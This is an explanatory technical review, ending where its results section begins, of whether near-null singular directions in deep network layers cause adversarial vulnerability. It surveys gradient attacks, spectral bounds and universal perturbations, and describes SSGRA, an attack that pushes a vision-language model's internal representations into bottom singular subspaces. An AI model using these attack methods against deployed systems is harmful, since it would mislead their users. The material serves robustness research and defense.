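# Do near-null singular directions inside deep networks make them vulnerable to adversarial perturbations?

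## Singular directions and adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a neural network give a wrong output. Researchers have studied these perturbations since 2013, mostly on images, and still disagree about what inside a network makes them effective. Some explanations involve the network's linear layers, the matrix multiplications that do most of its computing. A linear layer stretches its input in some directions and almost erases it in others, which are called near-null directions. Most earlier work attributes the vulnerability to the stretching, but *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to the near-null directions.

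### Attacks on images

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, an image classifier, labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest change that would make it give a different label they had chosen. In one set, AlexNet labelled every altered photograph an ostrich, although the average distortion was about 0.0065 with pixel values from 0 to 1. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. On handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable to people but left a network with 51% accuracy, while adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

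The best-known example is a photograph of a panda that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered to fool the classifier GoogLeNet in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, reports that GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3%. No pixel value changed by more than 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. Such a limit is called the perturbation budget, usually written ε. It applies to each pixel value separately, so the attacker can change all of them at once.

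Goodfellow and colleagues found the perturbation with a white-box gradient attack. "White-box" means that the attacker can read the network's weights and so can compute the gradient of the loss, that is, how fast the network's error would rise if each pixel value rose slightly. Their fast gradient sign method then adds ε wherever the gradient is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

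Here x is the image, J is the loss and η is the perturbation. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and clip the result back into the perturbation budget after each one. All of these attacks need a usable gradient with respect to the pixels.

Singular values describe how much a matrix scales the ordinary (Euclidean) length of a vector, and a perturbation that is invisible at every pixel may not be small by that measure. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and changing each by 0.007 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 2.7.

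### What a layer does to each direction

A linear layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix W. It usually adds a constant vector as well, which has no effect on how changes travel through. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes the matrix as W = UΣVᵀ: a rotation (possibly with a reflection), then a stretch along perpendicular axes, then another rotation. The columns of V are the right singular vectors v₁, v₂ and so on. Each is an input direction, and the layer turns it into an output direction uᵢ scaled by the singular value σᵢ:

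W vᵢ = σᵢ uᵢ

By convention the singular values run from largest to smallest.

A layer with weight matrix W = diag(10, 1, 0.001) has the three coordinate axes as its singular vectors. A perturbation of size 0.1 changes the output by 1 along the first axis, 0.1 along the second, and 0.0001 along the third. If an attacker spreads a perturbation of the same total size evenly over all three, the output changes by about 0.58, almost entirely along the first axis.

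The spectral norm of a matrix is its largest singular value, here 10, and is the most the matrix can enlarge any perturbation. The condition number is the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, here 10,000, and a matrix with a large ratio is ill-conditioned. Singh, Sinha and Krishnamurthy (2018) point out in *Neural Networks in Adversarial Setting and Ill-Conditioned Weight Space* that a large ratio can come from a high σ₁, a low σₙ (the smallest singular value) or both. For example, diag(10000, 1, 1) and diag(1, 1, 0.0001) both have a condition number of 10,000, but the first can enlarge a perturbation ten thousandfold and the second cannot enlarge one at all. A correlation between condition number and fragility therefore does not show which end of the spectrum is responsible.

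Real layers have hundreds or thousands of singular directions, so researchers group them. The top-k subspace is spanned by the k right singular vectors with the largest singular values, and the bottom-k subspace by the k with the smallest. Alignment is the share of a vector's squared length that lies in such a subspace. The vector (2, 1, 2) has a squared length of 9, of which 4 belongs to the third direction, so its alignment with the bottom-1 subspace of the example layer is 4/9, or 44%. The layer turns the vector into (20, 1, 0.002), nearly eliminating the component that held that 44%. For comparison, a random vector with 3,584 entries has an average alignment of only 0.3% with any ten-dimensional subspace.

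A near-null direction has a singular value close to zero, with no agreed cut-off. A change along an exact null direction has no effect on the output. Every layer with more inputs than outputs has such directions, because it has too few outputs to reflect every independent input change. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations*, show that a layer with n inputs has n − rank(W) independent null directions, where the rank is the number of non-zero singular values. They call perturbations within the space these directions span harmless, and they tested them on networks trained on small colour images. When they made a harmless perturbation 32 times larger, the error in the network's output stayed near 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error. With what they call the least harmful perturbation, the output error rose from 0.0003 to 0.0105, roughly in proportion to the perturbation's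 size, as expected from a small but non-zero factor. Likewise, in the example layer, an input change of 1,000 along the third direction moves the output by 1.

### Weights and Jacobians

The Jacobian of a layer is the matrix of its first derivatives: each entry gives the rate at which one output changes with one input. For a purely linear layer the Jacobian is W itself, whatever the input. That stops being true once an activation function follows, the non-linear step that a network applies to a layer's outputs. The simplest is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Dittmer, King and Maass (2018), in *Singular Values for ReLU Layers*, write the combination as

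ReLU(Wx) = Dₓ UΣVᵀ x

where Dₓ is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that depends on the input x.

For the input (1, 1, 1), every output of the example layer is positive, so the Jacobian is still diag(10, 1, 0.001). For (−1, 1, 1), the first output is −10, which ReLU sets to zero, and the Jacobian becomes diag(0, 1, 0.001). The direction that the weights stretch tenfold is now an exact null direction for this input and any other with a negative first entry. When U mixes the directions, zeroing some outputs also changes which input directions are singular directions. Dittmer and colleagues prove that ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, so a direction that is near-null in the weights stays near-null after it. A list of the weights' small singular values can therefore miss directions that ReLU makes null for a particular image.

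The chain rule multiplies these pieces together across the whole network. *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (2018) shows this in its derivation, where each further layer contributes its weight matrix and the derivative of the activation. The product can behave quite differently from its factors. If an earlier layer stretches a perturbation a thousandfold and sends it along the third direction of the example layer, the example layer shrinks it back to its original size.

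A gradient attack uses the same product in reverse, multiplying the gradient by the transpose of each weight matrix to carry it back towards the pixels. A transpose has the same singular values as the original matrix, so a layer attenuates a signal along a given singular direction by the same factor in both passes. In the example layer, a gradient signal of 1 arriving at the third output goes back as 0.001.

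Work on training often uses "Jacobian" for derivatives with respect to the weights, as Saratchandran and Lucey (2026) do in *Spectral Conditioning of Attention Improves Transformer Performance*. How well-conditioned a Jacobian is in their sense does not measure how the output responds to a changed image.

### Inside a transformer block

The 2026 preprint is about vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and text and produce text. They consist largely of transformer blocks. A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches, and a linear layer turns each patch into a vector, or token (*Skip-Attention*, 2023). In the 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL (Qwen Team, Alibaba, *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report*, 2025), the patches measure 14 by 14 pixels and each token has 1,280 entries. After 32 blocks, a small network merges each group of four neighbouring tokens into one vector of 3,584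 entries. A 224 by 224 image thus becomes 256 patches and then 64 image tokens, which go through the language model's 28 blocks together with the text tokens.

Every block has two main parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. Three weight matrices turn each token into a query, a key and a value. The block scores each query against the keys, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the values. The three matrices are fixed after training, but the weights in the average depend on the image, so attention as a whole has no single SVD.

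The other part is a feed-forward network, which handles each token separately. In Qwen2.5-VL's language model, two matrices, "gate" and "up", each expand the token from 3,584 entries to 18,944. The network applies a smooth activation to the gate matrix's output, multiplies the result entry by entry with the up matrix's output, and uses a "down" matrix to bring the product back to 3,584 entries. The down matrix has 15,360 more inputs than outputs, so it has at least that many exact null directions. The gate and up matrices have more outputs than inputs, so their shape doesn't force them to have null directions, and any near-null direction they have comes from their particular weights. A direction that the gate matrix almost erases can still get through the up matrix.

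Normalization layers and skip connections also complicate any argument from single layers. Normalization layers rescale each token to a standard size, so the effect of a perturbation depends partly on its size relative to the token that carries it. The Qwen2.5 language models place one such layer, RMSNorm, before each part of the block, according to the *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025). Skip connections add the input of each part to its output, which carries the original token forward along with the processed one. *Simplifying Transformer Blocks* (2023) reports that removing them from attention without other changes causes rank collapse, in which the tokens drift towards a single common vector and training suffers. *Orthogonal Self-Attention* (2026) likewise treats standard transformers as inherently unstable without skip connections.

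Adding a skip connection around the example layer gives a block with factors of 11, 2 and 1.001, compared with 10, 1 and 0.001 for the layer alone. A perturbation of 0.1 along the third direction then has size 0.1001 at the output, and the condition number drops from 10,000 to about 11. A near-null direction of a layer therefore need not be near-null for the block that contains it.

### The puzzle

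A layer strongly attenuates perturbations along its near-null singular directions, so these directions cannot make a network vulnerable by letting perturbations through largely intact. In the example layer, an attacker needs a perturbation 10,000 times as large along the third direction as along the first to move the output equally far. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues themselves call the bottom subspaces "information-attenuating". Measurements by Chen and colleagues support this: for perturbations of the same size, the output error was 0.0003 for the least harmful perturbation, 0.12 for random noise and 6.2 for an adversarial perturbation. A skip connection can carry a perturbation past the layer intact, but then the layer's small singular value contributes nothing to the damage.

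If near-null directions do make networks vulnerable, they must do it in some other way, and four readings remain:

- An attacker changes the image so that the useful signal, the part of the representation that the network needs for its answer, falls into the bottom subspace and the layer erases it.
- Small singular values weaken the gradients that an attack follows, so that a fragile network passes a test it ought to fail.
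- Large changes go unnoticed, because someone can alter an image visibly along a near-null direction while the network's answer stays the same.
- The layer erases so many directions that the later layers have too few features left to decide on, and an attacker has only those few to spoil.

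## The case that large singular values carry the attack

An adversarial perturbation is tiny at the input but large enough at the output to change the label, so the network must enlarge it. Most researchers therefore look for the cause of the vulnerability in the large singular values, which measure how much a layer can enlarge a change.

### A limit on how far the output can move

Take a network that alternates weight matrices W₁ to W_L with ReLU steps. A perturbation η leaves the first layer at most σ₁(W₁) times as long as it entered, where σ₁ is the spectral norm. ReLU never lengthens it, the second layer multiplies its length by at most σ₁(W₂), and so on to the end. If f(x) is the list of scores that the network gives to the possible labels, then

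‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖ ≤ σ₁(W_L) · … · σ₁(W₂) · σ₁(W₁) · ‖η‖

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, trace this use of layer-wise spectral norms to Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 paper.

The bound means that a small perturbation can change the label only if the layers can enlarge it enough. For example, if the scores must move by 5 to change the label and the perturbation has a length of 0.1, the product of the spectral norms must be at least 50. No single layer needs a large spectral norm, since ten layers with a spectral norm of 1.5 already give a product of about 58. A skip connection can increase a layer's factor by as much as 1, so a layer with a spectral norm of 0.5 can contribute a factor of 1.5.

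However, a large product doesn't prove that a network is vulnerable, because the bound is often far too high. A perturbation grows by the full product only if it reaches every layer along that layer's top direction. If the example layer diag(10, 1, 0.001) feeds into diag(0.001, 1, 10), the product of the spectral norms is 100, but the two layers together act as diag(0.01, 1, 0.01) and cannot enlarge any perturbation. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, call the product "overly pessimistic" because top directions are unlikely to line up perfectly and because it doesn't account for the outputs that ReLU sets to zero.

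The bound also has to hold for every possible input, including inputs that don't resemble images. Roth and colleagues illustrate the problem with an ideal classifier whose scores stay constant wherever there are real images and jump sharply in the empty regions between classes. No small perturbation of a real image would fool this classifier, but the jumps would make its bound very large.

### The worst small perturbation

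A calculation at one particular image avoids both problems. As long as a perturbation is too small to switch any ReLU output on or off, the whole network acts on it as a single matrix, the Jacobian at that image:

A(x) = W_L D_{L−1} W_{L−1} … D₁ W₁

Each D is the diagonal matrix for one ReLU step. Now write the perturbation as a sum of the right singular vectors of A, η = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … The squared length of the output change is then

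‖Aη‖² = σ₁²c₁² + σ₂²c₂² + …

For a perturbation of fixed length, the squares of the c's have a fixed sum. The output moves furthest when c₁² makes up the whole sum, so the worst perturbation points along v₁, the right singular vector with the largest singular value.

Moving the scores a long way is not quite what an attacker wants, though. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the label as it was. An attacker wants to raise the loss, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is

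Aᵀg = σ₁(u₁·g)v₁ + σ₂(u₂·g)v₂ + …

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores. Each direction enters in proportion to its singular value, but also in proportion to how much its output matters for the loss. With A = diag(10, 1, 0.001) and g = (1, 1, 1), the gradient is (10, 1, 0.001), and the near-null direction holds only about a hundred-millionth of its squared length. With g = (0, 0, 1) the near-null direction would be the only one that raised the loss at all, although it would raise it very slowly. The first-order argument for the top of the spectrum thus needs the strongly stretched outputs to have some influence on the decision.

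Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) show in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that an attacker who can change each pixel value by up to ε can raise the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. In the earlier example, a colour image has 150,528 pixel values and the budget is 0.007. If every entry of the gradient is only 0.001 in size, a perturbation with all the right signs raises the loss by about 1.05. With random signs, most of the contributions cancel and the loss typically changes by about 0.003. This is why a network can withstand noise and still fail against an attack of the same size. The formula is exact only for infinitely small perturbations, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that other terms could dominate for larger ones. In their experiments, the first-order term dominated,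 and vulnerability rose and fell with the average size of the gradient.

Attacks that take many steps are concentrated even more in the top direction. Roth and colleagues show that such an attack resembles the power method, a standard procedure for finding a matrix's top singular vector. Each step multiplies the perturbation by A in the forward pass and by Aᵀ in the backward pass. In the example, this multiplies the perturbation's three components by 100, 1 and 0.000001, so after a few steps almost only the first remains. They prove that training a network on the attack's output amounts to penalizing the Jacobian's largest stretch around the training images, if the attack maximizes the distance between the clean and perturbed scores. In their experiments, adversarial perturbations aligned with the dominant singular vectors, and adversarial training reduced the singular values.

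The sign step in many attacks complicates such alignment measurements. In the three-dimensional example, the fast gradient sign method changes every coordinate by ε, so a third of the perturbation's squared length lies along the near-null direction, where it has almost no effect on the output. A perturbation can overlap with a near-null direction simply because the attacker can change every pixel by up to ε without having to change the others less.

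### Universal perturbations from top singular vectors

If the same few directions dominate at every image, an attacker could use a single "universal" perturbation on all the images. Researchers measure its success by the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label it changes.

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, built universal perturbations from singular vectors. They chose a hidden layer, took the Jacobian from the pixels to that layer's output for each of 64 images, and stacked the 64 matrices into one. Then they searched for the generalized singular vector of this matrix that changes the stacked output most under a per-pixel limit. Storing such a matrix would take roughly 30 terabytes, so they used the power method, which only needs products with the matrix and its transpose.

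They allowed changes of up to 10 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, more than five times the limit in the panda example, and tested on 50,000 photographs. The best perturbation for each network fooled VGG-19 on 60% of them, VGG-16 on 52% and ResNet50 on 44%. A perturbation constructed from only 16 images fooled VGG-19 56% of the time, whereas an earlier method needed about 3,000 images for similar results. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) offers a theorem to explain why this kind of method works. According to the theorem, the method recovers the main direction that a classifier's gradients at many images share.

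However, the size of the singular value predicted success poorly. Of the four VGG-19 layers that Khrulkov and Oseledets list, the one with the smallest singular value, 785, gave the best perturbation. A layer with a singular value of 1,275 reached a fooling rate of only 33%, and one with 3,064 reached 52%. They saw a rough correspondence between networks, with larger singular values in the networks that were easier to fool. ResNet50 fits this pattern, but the two VGG networks don't, at least in the four layers listed for both. VGG-16 has the larger singular value in all four, but its best fooling rate is lower than VGG-19's.

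A large change at a hidden layer may not be the change that later layers are most sensitive to. The perturbations also looked like patterns of edges, and some fooled another network more often than the perturbation computed for that network did. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that image classifiers all learn to detect edges, so edge-like noise disrupts them all. If so, the attack's success depends on what the top direction represents as well as how strongly the network stretches it.

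Yan and Tian (2025), in *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models*, used the weights alone. Their attack, IntriUAP, computes the top right singular vector vₖ of every linear layer and follows a perturbation ξ through the network. If δₖ(ξ) is what arrives at layer k, the attack maximizes

|δ₁(ξ)·v₁| + |δ₂(ξ)·v₂| + … + |δ_L(ξ)·v_L|

The attack needs no labels, loss function or photographs. The sum it maximizes grows when the perturbation aligns with a layer's top singular direction, and also when the perturbation is larger by the time it reaches the layer.

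The fooling rates below use the same budget of 10 out of 255 and the same 50,000 photographs. Cos-UAP is an earlier attack that also needs no photographs.

| Network | IntriUAP, all layers | IntriUAP, first half of the network | Cos-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.0% | 90.0% | 91.1% |
| VGG-16 | 93.4% | 67.1% | 89.5% |
| VGG-19 | 92.3% | 78.6% | 86.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 60.4% | 56.2% | 87.6% |
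| ResNet152 | 65.5% | not given | 65.4% |

According to the abstract, giving the attack access to only half of the layers lowers its fooling rate by 4%. That fits AlexNet and GoogLeNet, but on VGG-16 the rate dropped by 26 percentage points. The fooling rate also depends on the starting pattern. The best results came from a pattern built around the average colour values of the ImageNet photographs. With uniform noise instead, the rate fell to 80.4% on VGG-16 and 48.0% on ResNet152.

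IntriUAP did best on AlexNet and the VGG networks, which are plain chains of layers, the kind of network that the product bound describes most accurately. Yan and Tian extend the bound to ResNet, but it fails for skip connections. If all the weights inside a skip block were zero, the product of their norms would be zero, but the block would still pass its input on at full size. Such side routes may explain the weaker results on ResNet152 and GoogLeNet, although these networks also differ from the others in other ways.

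Yan and Tian's attack uses only the top singular vectors and reaches a fooling rate of over 90%, which is strong evidence that these directions are enough for an attack. It is weaker evidence that only these directions would work, because they compare their attack with other methods but not with the same attack aimed at lower singular vectors.

### Attacks confined to weak directions

An experiment on input images comes closer to that missing comparison. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, collected perturbations from DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters a label. They stacked these perturbations into a matrix and used its singular vectors to rank the directions of image space. They then reran DeepFool within chosen groups of directions. It found small perturbations only where it could use the directions that the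 network also relies on for classification. When they reduced the images themselves to the top-ranked directions, the networks still classified many of them correctly, but they did not when the images were reduced to the same number of bottom-ranked directions.

The ranking comes from an attack's own output, so the attack should do well in the top directions. The classification result doesn't have this problem, and ranking directions by how sharply the boundary between two labels curves showed the same pattern. The scores barely changed along the flattest directions, even over long distances. Jetley and colleagues conclude that accuracy and vulnerability come from the same directions, so suppressing the vulnerability always loses some accuracy.

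They tested this on AlexNet by shrinking 2,000 photographs from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarging them again, which discards fine detail. Accuracy fell from 57.75% to 48.10%, and the fooling rate of the original perturbations fell from 100% to 41.65%. Most of this gain in robustness disappeared when they made the perturbations ten times larger, which raised the fooling rate to 88.30%. The larger perturbations were still only about 1.5% of the length of an average image.

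### Compression and a few strong directions

Compression lets researchers change a network's spectrum deliberately. When a few singular values dominate a weight matrix, engineers can drop the rest and store a smaller matrix. Barsbey and colleagues argue that concentrating the spectrum in this way makes networks more vulnerable. The sum of the squared singular values measures a matrix's overall size, and its square root is called the Frobenius norm. If that sum is 400 and is spread evenly over 400 singular values, each of them equals 1. If the sum stays at 400 but only four singular values are nonzero, at least one must be 10 or more.

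Barsbey and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 400 units on handwritten digits, with a penalty on the sum of the singular values to concentrate the spectrum. They held the Frobenius norm fixed so the penalty could not just shrink all the weights. Accuracy under attack fell as the penalty grew stronger. In a related test on networks with two hidden layers, their theoretical bound had a correlation of 0.947 with the measured harm from attacks.

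This procedure both raises the largest singular values and lowers the smallest, so the fall in accuracy alone fits either explanation. Two further measurements support the explanation based on large singular values. As the spectrum became more concentrated, the adversarial perturbations aligned more closely with the dominant singular vectors and displaced the hidden representation further relative to its original length. There is no reason to expect this larger displacement from an attack that works through erasure.

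In another experiment, they concentrated the weights in a few neurons instead of a few singular directions. This made the networks vulnerable to universal perturbations as well as to perturbations tailored to one image. Scaling up all the weights made the networks more vulnerable only to tailored perturbations. This difference would be expected if concentration creates a few strong directions that many images share. They found the same loss of robustness from concentrated neurons in a vision transformer and in CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

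### What spectral-norm penalties leave free

If large singular values are the problem, the obvious remedy is to penalize them during training. A penalty by Yoshida and Miyato, which Roth and colleagues rederive, adds the following to the loss:

(λ/2) · [σ₁(W₁)² + σ₁(W₂)² + … + σ₁(W_L)²]

For each matrix, the gradient of this penalty is λσ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, where λ sets the penalty's strength. The gradient involves only the top singular value and its two vectors. A step that reduces the top singular value by a tenth changes the example layer from diag(10, 1, 0.001) to diag(9, 1, 0.001) and leaves the other two directions unchanged.

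The penalty is therefore the same for diag(1, 1, 1), diag(1, 1, 0.001), and diag(1, 1, 0), which erases the third direction. Small singular values can still change during training, but only through the rest of the loss. Two related methods also leave near-null directions in place. Dividing a matrix by its spectral norm turns the example layer into diag(1, 0.1, 0.0001), with the same condition number of 10,000 and an even smaller third value. Ordinary weight decay shrinks every singular value by the same factor at each step. To keep small singular values away from zero, a method has to constrain the whole spectrum, as orthogonal layers and condition-number penalties do.

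Roth and colleagues instead propose penalizing the spectral norm of the full Jacobian at the training images. This targets the amplification an attacker can use near real images and avoids the looseness of the product bound. It takes about as much compute as adversarial training and still acts only on the largest singular value. Better robustness after any of these penalties would support the view that attacks succeed because the network enlarges perturbations, but it would leave open whether near-null directions also contribute to the vulnerability.

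### Directions in which the data hardly vary

Some results connect adversarial perturbations with directions in which the data vary little. These results do not support the near-null hypothesis, which is about small singular values of the weights. Images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) reports that 153 directions capture 95% of the variance in a standard set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. The digits vary little in most of the other directions, but the weights of a network trained on them need not have small singular values there.

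Melamed and colleagues study the extreme case in which the training data do not vary at all in ℓ of the d input dimensions. Training changes a first-layer neuron's weights by adding multiples of the training inputs. Since these inputs have no component in the unused directions, the weights there stay at their random starting values. They are of normal size, and the network responds to them as soon as an attacker adds something in those directions. If k of the m neurons are active for an image, the gradient in the unused directions very probably has a length of at least

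√(kℓ / 2md)

With half the neurons active and half the dimensions unused, this is about 0.35. They also prove that a single direction can work for many images, with a perturbation much smaller than a typical image. That proof requires far more unused dimensions than neurons, and both results assume a two-layer network in which only the first layer is trained.

Their two remedies, smaller initial weights and L2 regularization, both reduce the gradient in the unused directions. L2 regularization shrinks all weights a little at every step. At 0.1% per step, the untrained weights fall to 0.7% of their initial size after 5,000 steps. Both remedies make the network more robust by bringing the first layer closer to erasing these directions, which contrasts with the near-null hypothesis. In an experiment with three-layer networks on digits reduced to 32 dimensions, smaller initial weights increased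 the perturbation an attacker needed outside the data's subspace and made almost no difference inside it.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that leftover random weights cannot be the main cause, because they would stop mattering if training ran to convergence. In their model, each cluster of images has a small random offset in the directions that carry no information. The network learns these offsets during training, and an attacker can use the resulting weights. They prove that, for two-layer networks, the perturbation needed for an attack shrinks as the number of such directions grows. The two papers give different origins for the weights, but in both the attack succeeds because the network responds to a direction along which the data hardly vary. A near-null direction of a layer is different, because the layer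 hardly responds to it however much the data vary along it.

The wording of a 2024 workshop paper, *Adversarial Attacks as Near-Zero Eigenvalues in the Empirical Kernel of Neural Networks*, sounds even closer to the near-null hypothesis. A kernel matrix has one row and one column for each input, and each entry measures how similarly the trained network treats two inputs. According to the abstract, adversarial examples are inputs that produce near-zero eigenvalues in this matrix. Two attacks, including DeepFool, consistently shifted the eigenvalues towards zero in fully connected and convolutional networks.

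These eigenvalues describe relations between inputs, and they can be tiny even when no layer has a near-null direction. For example, if two inputs of length 1 have an inner product of 0.999 and pass through an identity layer, whose singular values all equal 1, their matrix of inner products has eigenvalues of 1.999 and 0.001. The second is small because the inputs are nearly the same, not because the layer shrinks any direction.

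## The case that near-null directions are an attack surface

Small singular values cannot enlarge a perturbation, so research on amplification has had little reason to study them. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues argue that this research has therefore overlooked another way to attack a network. An attacker who can change an image so that the layers erase the information supporting the correct answer does not need a direction that the layers amplify.

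A layer shrinks whatever part of a representation lies in its bottom subspace, and according to the theory of inverse problems, no method can stably recover information lost in this way. The researchers therefore hypothesize that an attack that moves a representation into a layer's bottom subspace should leave later layers with little of the image's meaning, and that doing so at several layers should weaken that meaning further. They test this hypothesis by building an attack based on it.

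The hypothesis concerns the whole representation, whereas the amplification explanation concerns the perturbation added to it. The example layer diag(10, 1, 0.001) turns the token (2, 1, 2) into (20, 1, 0.002). If an attack moves 99% of the token's squared length into the third direction and the length stays at 3, as it would after a normalization layer, the token becomes roughly (0.27, 0.13, 2.98). The layer turns this into (2.7, 0.13, 0.003), which is 13% as long as the original output. The token had to move by about 2.2, so erasing this much of the output requires a large change in the representation, even if the change to the pixels is small.

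### Unstable reconstructions

The claim about lost information comes from medical imaging. A scanner records measurements y = Ax, where x is the image and the matrix A describes the physics of the scan. A computer then has to recover x from y, which is an inverse problem. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) often collects only some of the possible measurements, which leaves A with many null directions.

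Suppose that A is diag(10, 1, 0.001). The image (1, 1, 1) gives the measurements (10, 1, 0.001), and dividing each measurement by its singular value recovers the image. If noise adds 0.01 to the third measurement, the same division gives (1, 1, 11), so the method has enlarged the error a thousandfold. A reconstruction is unstable when a small change in the measurements causes a large change in the resulting image. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues describe this with the local Lipschitz constant of the reconstruction method Γ:

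L_ε(Γ, y) = the largest value of ‖Γ(y′) − Γ(y)‖ / ‖y′ − y‖ for any y′ within ε of y

For the method that divides by the singular values, this constant is 1,000. A method that ignored the third measurement and always put a zero in its place would be stable, but it would miss any difference that lies only along the third direction, which in a real scan might be a tumour.

Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020) prove in *The troublesome kernel* that any method that accurately recovers two images whose difference lies close to the null space (also called the kernel) must be unstable. For example, the images (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 5) are 5 apart, but their measurements differ by only 0.005. If a method recovers both to within 0.5, its two outputs are at least 4 apart, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 4/0.005 = 800. If the third singular value were exactly zero, both images would give the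 same measurements and no method could recover both.

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, looked for instability in six neural networks that reconstruct images from MRI or computed tomography (CT) scans. For a network f, their algorithm searches for an image change r that makes

‖f(y + Ar) − f(y)‖

as large as possible while r stays small. One of the networks, Deep MRI, worked from 33% of the measurements. Almost invisible changes turned its high-quality reconstruction into a nearly unrecognizable one. A smaller change had an effect that may be more dangerous in a hospital, because it produced false structures that looked physically plausible.

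They also added playing-card symbols and the letters "CAN U SEE IT" to the images to test whether the networks preserved visible details. A CT network trained only on pictures of ellipses lost all of these details. Deep MRI kept them, although its training images contained no such symbols. Networks that were very stable in one of these tests tended to be very unstable in the other.

This experiment supports the near-null hypothesis less than it may seem to. To check that the networks were at fault and not an ill-conditioned scan, Antun and colleagues also ran established methods without neural networks on each scan, and these remained stable. An explanation based on the null space could still fit this result. The theorem by Gottschling and colleagues suggests that near-null directions in the scan do no harm by themselves, but that a network becomes unstable when it has learned to fill in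 the missing details. Antun and colleagues also call the problems of classifying and reconstructing images "totally unrelated". A classifier's output has to jump somewhere between "cat" and "no cat", whereas stable and accurate methods exist for reconstructing an MRI image.

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues describe the step from scanners to VLMs as an analogy. The analogy is incomplete because a VLM multiplies by its weight matrices and never divides by their singular values. In the scanner example, an error of 0.01 along the third direction became 10, but a layer with the same matrix would reduce it to 0.00001. The loss of information carries over to VLMs, but the instability would carry over only if later layers filled in what an earlier layer had erased, as a reconstruction method does. The preprint contains no evidence that later layers do this.

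### Measuring alignment

To test the hypothesis, they need a number for how much of a representation lies in a chosen subspace. For N tokens h₁ to h_N and k right singular vectors v₁ to v_k, they define

Ψ = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ (vⱼ·hᵢ / ‖hᵢ‖)²

The inner sum is the alignment of one token. The outer sum and the factor 1/N average it over all tokens. The result is 0 if no token has any component in the subspace and 1 if every token lies entirely inside it.

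Suppose the tokens (2, 1, 2) and (0, 3, 4) enter the example layer, and the subspace is the third direction. The first token's alignment is 4/9, or 0.44, and the second's is 16/25, or 0.64. Ψ is their average, 0.54. Because the formula divides by each token's length, (200, 100, 200) would contribute the same amount to Ψ as (2, 1, 2).

The formula uses the singular values only to rank the directions. The layer diag(1.2, 1.1, 1) has a bottom direction whose singular value is 1, so a token lying entirely along it would keep its full length. A high Ψ therefore indicates erasure only in layers whose smallest singular values are close to zero.

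### The attack

Their attack is called the Spectral Subspace Guided Representation Attack, or SSGRA. It extends the Blockwise Similarity Attack (BSA), an existing attack on VLMs that tries to make the internal representations of the altered image as unlike the original ones as possible. SSGRA adds a reward for alignment with bottom subspaces. For a clean image x and its altered copy xₐ, it maximizes

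−λ · Σ cos(h(x), h(xₐ)) + (1 − λ) · Σₘ Ψ(zₘ(xₐ), Vₘ)

The first sum covers every token at the output of every vision and language block. The cosine is 1 if a token keeps its original direction, 0 if it has turned by a right angle and −1 if it points the opposite way, so the minus sign rewards the attack for turning tokens away from their original directions. In the second sum, zₘ(xₐ) is the set of tokens entering layer m, and Vₘ contains a fixed number of that layer's right singular vectors with the smallest singular values.

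The setting λ ranges from 1, where the attack uses only the BSA term, to 0, where it uses only alignment. Intermediate values are hard to interpret because the two sums differ so much in size. For a 224 by 224 image in Qwen2.5-VL, the first sum has about 10,000 terms for the image tokens alone, while each selected layer adds a single number between 0 and 1 to the second. Tuning on Qwen2.5-VL led to λ = 0, so the attack that produced the largest gains did not use the BSA term.

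SSGRA targets only the layers that gave the strongest attacks when Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues tried each layer of the vision encoder, the fusion module and the language model separately on a small validation set. They computed the SVD of each selected weight matrix before the attack began, since the weights do not change. The attack starts from faint random noise. At each step it runs the altered image through the model, calculates both sums, uses Adam, a standard gradient-based optimizer, to adjust the pixels, and clips the perturbation to the budget.

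Ψ uses the tokens that enter a layer, so its gradient does not have to pass back through that layer. The attack therefore avoids the layer's attenuation of gradients along its near-null directions. The gradient still has to pass through all the earlier layers to reach the pixels.

### Results on three models

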